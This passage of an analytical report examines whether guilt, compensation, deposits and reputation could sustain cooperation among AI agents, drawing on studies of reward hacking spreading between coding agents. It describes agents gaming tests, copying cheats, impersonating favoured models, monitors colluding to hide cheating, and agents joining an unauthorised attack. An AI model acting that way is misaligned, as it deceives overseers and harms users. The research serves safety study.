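Customers may also reward cheating that they can't see. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that systems which divide coding tasks among several agents can come to favour agents that reward hack, meaning they pass automated checks without really solving the task. This is presumably because cheating makes their work look more successful. Under that kind of selection, admitting a fault makes an agent look worse than the ones that cheat, and punishing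 itself puts it further behind.

### When thousands of copies change together

A new strategy in the models usually starts with one mutant, but an update to deployed agents can change a large share of the population overnight. This helps a guilt rule become common enough to succeed. In the earlier example with γ = 1.5 and a monitoring cost of 0.1, social-guilt agents earned more than defectors only once they made up about 12% of the population. A lone mutant's strategy seldom spreads that far, but a provider that runs more than 12% of the agents could reach that share with one release.

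Updates can also remove the protection just as fast. Suppose everyone has social guilt at γ = 1.1 with free monitoring, and a provider running half the agents retrains them to cooperate unconditionally. Nobody loses at first, but a defector would now earn 1.00 a round, compared with 0.90 for the unconditional cooperators and 0.89 for the remaining social-guilt agents. With these payoffs, defectors have the advantage once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44% of the population. In the imitation model, unconditional cooperators had to reach that share through a long run of individual copying.

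Social guilt was very stable when agents tolerated one offence before punishing themselves, provided that all guilty agents had the same threshold. Copies of one model can meet this condition, which looked doubtful earlier, because a developer can give every copy the same threshold. Two developers would still have to agree on one. Copies also tend to share mistakes, so a model that misreads who is at fault will probably do so in many relationships at once.

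### What agents copy from one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

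Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no label showing whether it had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

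Payoff had less influence than the Fermi rule would suggest. In a separate experiment, agents saw a teammate's cheat in a shared record. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. Under the Fermi rule at β = 1, an agent copies somebody who earns one point less 27% of the time. The comparison is loose because honest code could not pass the faulty test, so the cheat was still the only working method the agents could see, even after the penalty.

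This is a problem for any rule that relies on public self-punishment. An agent that cheats, publicly punishes itself and then reforms has also shown others how to cheat, and they may copy the cheating without the self-punishment. Vaid tested warnings from honest agents, but not confessions by the cheater. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, while a note placed in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference. Warnings also worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. An agent that wants to repair the damage should therefore warn others quickly as well as compensate the victim.

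The copied habit of cheating did not last when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So cheating could spread when it was rare but did not persist in the long run. A guilt rule that agents merely copied from one another would probably fade the same way, unless memory, instructions or training renewed it.

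Models also differ in how readily they copy cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance in one version or setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Hu's team also found that agents based on small open-weight models could lead stronger closed models to cheat, so a provider that trains its own agents well still has to consider which other agents they work with.

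### Which language-model strategies gain ground

Several teams have run evolutionary contests with language models, but none let agents pay compensation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) began with 24 agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Gemini model. After each phase, the team multiplied the number of agents using a strategy by the square of its score relative to the average strategy, then rounded. A strategy that scored 20% above average thus grew by about 44%. This method leaves much less to chance than the Fermi rule.

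The team varied the chance that a game would end after each round. The table shows the final populations for the newer pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column is not from the experiment and was calculated by applying the earlier limits on the guilt cost to this game's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0).

| Chance of ending | Gemini agents | OpenAI agents | Most common strategy | Guilt costs that could keep out both kinds of defector |
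|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian, with 7 | 1.5 to about 17 |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | No change from the start | 1.5 to 6 |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini, with 16 | None |

The Bayesian strategy guesses which simple rule its opponent is following and plays the best reply. When games usually ended after one round, Gemini defected almost every time, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out. Guilt would not have saved it, because with so few later rounds, cooperation is worth about 0.7 points after the first move, but a guilt penalty has to be at least 1.5 to deter repeated defection.

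Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often a model resumed cooperating after exploiting its partner, which they call being "apologetic". This is the closest behavior to repair in their contests, since an offender that resumes cooperation may have to accept retaliation. In a tournament that added Claude 3 Haiku, Claude resumed cooperation 65% of the time, OpenAI's model 32% and Gemini 16%. Claude grew from four agents to five, OpenAI's model shrank from four to three, and Gemini grew from four to six. How often a model resumed cooperation therefore did not determine whether it gained agents. The models are now old, and the team ran each tournament only once.

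In a study from May, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write complete strategies instead of choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three kinds of prompt. Populations of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process, in which higher earners are more likely to reproduce and each new agent replaces one chosen at random. When the three types started in equal numbers and made no errors, cooperative strategies took over more often than either other type in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

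Errors made cooperation much harder to establish. Among populations that began with eight aggressive agents out of 12 and used strategies written from the standard prompt, 12% to 36% became entirely aggressive in runs without errors. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the range rose to 52% to 63%, and the highest rate across all three prompts was 77%, above the 67% expected by chance alone. Contrition or compensation might help most under these conditions. But agents could only cooperate or defect, so a strategy could accept retaliation after an error but could not compensate the other agent.

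*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the contest in August with four Chinese models. This time the same model translated all the strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. When the strategies started in equal numbers and played without errors, aggressive strategies written from the standard prompt took over in 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs. The highest figure for any prompt was 23%. Cooperative strategies led in only six of the 12 combinations, and neutral ones led in the other six. A neutral lead doesn't necessarily mean less cooperation, because under the standard prompt the neutral strategies cooperated with each other and with cooperative ones in practically every round.

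Larger populations may behave differently. The May paper mentions work by Willis and colleagues in which hundreds of agents copied successful strategies, and newer models led to worse outcomes.

### What could a guilt cost be for software?

A guilt penalty works as it does in the models only if it reduces whatever determines which agents spread. Writing a sentence of regret takes negligible computing, and an agent that plans to cheat again can do it just as easily. Fining one copy of a model also achieves little if that copy stops running when the task ends and nobody else loses anything.

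| Possible cost | Who bears it | Can the victim receive it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid after an offence | The agent's owner | Yes | The owner may refuse to pay |
| Forfeited deposit | The agent's owner | Yes | Somebody has to hold it and judge the offence |
| Computing time | Whoever pays for the computing | Only if spent on work for the victim | Wasted time is hard to verify |
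| Lost reputation | Whoever keeps using the identity | No | The agent may start again under a new name |

Penalties taken from money or deposits have the advantage of falling on the owner, who receives the gains from cheating. An agent could also give up computing time, which would be pure self-punishment if the time were wasted and repair if it were spent fixing the victim's problem.

There is little direct evidence on deposits. Cassel and colleagues cite the benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), in which current frontier models defected by default unless they had mechanisms such as contracts. A deposit is a simple way to enforce a contract because the money is set aside before any offence occurs.

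In theory the charge must exceed the gain from cheating, c, but that assumes partners notice every offence. If they notice only a share q of them, cheating stops being worthwhile when

qγ > c.

If c = 1 and partners notice half of an agent's offences, the agent has to lose more than 2 points each time they catch it. If b = 2, paying all of that to the victim would leave the victim better off than mutual cooperation would. The holder of the deposit could prevent this by paying the victim no more than b and keeping or destroying the rest.

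### Can partners see whether an agent will make amends?

Social guilt requires agents to distinguish partners that will accept a penalty and reform from those that won't. Unlike people, software agents can publish the programs that make their decisions. To test whether language models can predict behavior from such code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled.

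This accuracy looks more than sufficient to make pretending unprofitable, since by the earlier calculation partners need to catch only about 17% of false displays of guilt. But if agents misjudged 12% of honest programs, at least one agent would reject the other in about 23% of honest pairs. Newer models may read code more accurately, and agents could check a program by running it.

Being able to read a partner's code didn't ensure cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games. Some agents had instructions to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive where useful, and some to maximise their own payoff. They then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become stable, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game,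 where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other, the payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that reciprocity is easy to program for the prisoner's dilemma, as tit for tat, but harder for the Coin Game. The same would apply to guilt. A promise to accept a penalty after defecting is simple to write if an offence is one labelled move, but much harder if the offence might be a late delivery or a misleading summary. The experiment also assumed that the published program would be the one that ran. Most deployed language-model agents make decisions using billions of numerical weights, which a partner couldn't interpret even if it had them.

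### Long relationships and lasting reputations

Many agents meet once, finish a task and shut down. Guilt can work in such encounters only if something links one encounter to the next. A reputation that follows an agent from partner to partner could do this.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained 15 learning agents to play the prisoner's dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five. Each agent formed opinions of the others and averaged them with the opinions of nearby agents. An agent gained standing by cooperating and lost it by defecting against an observer that had cooperated. Mutual defection did not count. As in social guilt, harm mattered only when the other side had behaved well. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputations learned to defect.

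The result is weaker evidence for gossip than it first appears. Each agent learned from

payoff + reputation,

where reputation ran from −1 to 1. Defecting gained an agent 1 point in a round, but the difference between the worst and best reputation was worth 2 points in every round. Wu and Silva had in effect given every agent a felt penalty. An agent without that term would earn 3 points among cooperators instead of 2, and since each player chose one action for its whole group, the others couldn't punish it without also defecting on one another. Among deployed agents, a bad reputation would have to cost real business.

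Their second game, Harvest, came closer to this, because agents could see who had a bad reputation and temporarily remove them from play. Average returns were above 110 with reputation and about 50 without it. Sharing opinions across the whole population gave the highest returns but the least equal ones. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with a bad reputation became targets for everybody and may have found it hard to recover. That would discourage repair, since an offender has no reason to make amends if it will stay excluded anyway. Limited gossip avoided most of this inequality. Another remedy would be to record the repair alongside the offence, but the agents in this study could improve their standing only through later good conduct.

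All of this relied on truthful gossip from a fixed set of agents. An agent that could lie about its competitors would have the same opportunities as the false accusers described earlier.

### Stable neighbours and cheap monitoring

Some deployed agents have stable neighbours. Two companies' purchasing and sales agents might deal with each other for years, though agents in an open marketplace may never meet again. On a lattice, fixed neighbours helped social guilt persist by letting small groups of guilty agents support one another. But in Vaid's networks, cheating also spread between neighbours. It reached 26% of agents in clustered networks and 34% in random ones, a difference too uncertain to show that clustering protects agents.

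Checking partners' work may be practical. An AI reviewer in another of Vaid's experiments approved only one of 172 cheats, and the effort of reading a short program is probably small compared with the damage a bad one can do. But the monitoring cost also has to be low relative to c. In the well-mixed model with 100 agents, b = 2 and γ = 1.1, a monitoring cost above about 16% of c prevented social guilt from spreading when it was rare.

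Detection also has to discourage further cheating. Although the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated as well. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. This suggests that under a guilt rule, the record should show partners that an agent offended and punished itself, but not how to repeat the offence.

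### How new identities defeat repair

An offender that can cheaply take a new name has an alternative to paying. Let e be everything it loses by dropping its old identity, including any deposit, the good reputation it had built up and the price of registering again. A charge that both deters cheating and is worth paying has to satisfy

c < γ < e.

If an agent loses nothing by replacing its identity, no penalty works. Raising the penalty γ makes matters worse, because more offenders switch identities instead of accepting it.

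The damage this does depends on how partners treat newcomers. Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1, and a cheat can always find a new partner. The table compares the cheat's income with that of an honest agent that stays for ten rounds. These figures are calculated from the payoffs, not taken from a published simulation.

| How partners treat a newcomer | Honest agent, per round | Cheat that keeps changing its name, per round |
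|---|---|---|
| Cooperate at once | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Cooperate at once, but require a deposit of 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Follow the social-guilt rule | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Contrite agents cooperate at once, so a cheat can take 2 points from one, disappear and do the same to the next. Social-guilt agents are better protected because they defect at first and cooperate only after a newcomer has punished itself. A cheat therefore loses a round and 1.1 points each time it takes a new name, before it can take anything from them, but honest agents lose the same when they join.

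A deposit protects partners without that waste, because honest agents get it back. It has to be larger than c if the cheat can exploit a partner only once, or larger than kc if it can do so for k rounds before anybody notices. But owners with little money may be unable to enter, even if their agents are honest.

It also matters whether an agent's reputation belongs to the model, to a single copy of it, or to the owner's account. If all copies of a model share one reputation, an owner whose agent cheats keeps the gain, while the damage to the reputation is spread across the model's other users. If each copy has its own reputation, it disappears when that copy shuts down. Attaching the reputation to the owner's account avoids both problems, provided that the owner can't open another account for free.

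Agents also need to check the identities that others claim. In a test by Cassel and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 shared resources with another agent 51% of the time when that agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a strong effect, while the team detected no effect of the actual model. A dishonest agent could therefore get better treatment by taking the name of a favoured model.

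### Whom does the cooperation serve?

Cooperation between agents isn't always good for the people who use them. Cassel and colleagues studied welfare regard, a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another agent for that agent's own sake. They measured only behaviour that looked like welfare regard, in five models and seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour in 38% of cases on average, and the other models in 27% to 32%. Some of it was useful for teamwork, as when two agents shared a queue for computing time and some models gave up places so that the other agent could make progress.

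Concern for one another's welfare could also make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate. Developers often use one model to check another's work, which fails if the two protect each other. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR attributed their participation to "a general inclination to help their peers", and some agents sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. It is unclear whether concern for one another's welfare motivated them, and Cassel and colleagues say nobody has yet established a link between such concern and collusion in current models.

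A guilt rule could carry the same risk without any concern for welfare. Suppose a monitoring agent overlooks a coding agent's cheating, and the coding agent later returns the favour. Between the two this is ordinary cooperation, with a benefit b and a cost c, but the user bears the harm. The conditions for guilt to last depend on b, c, γ, the monitoring cost and the number of rounds, but not on harm to outsiders. If the monitor counts reporting its partner as an offence, guilt will push it to stay silent or to compensate the partner after reporting it.

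Developers would therefore have to define an offence by its effect on users and the public as well as on the other agent. Hiding a partner's misconduct would then be an offence, and reporting it would require no amends. Getting agents to follow this rule would be harder than writing it, particularly when users can't see what the agents have agreed.

Guilt lasts in long relationships between agents that recognise each other, so a developer could also try to keep monitors from colluding by replacing them often, hiding their identities and preventing them from paying or rewarding the agents they check. Hiding the model's name may be especially useful, because Claude responded so strongly to it. Applying these measures to every agent would damage an honest team, because its members need to recognise one another to make amends. The measures make more sense for the few agents whose job is to report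 on the rest.
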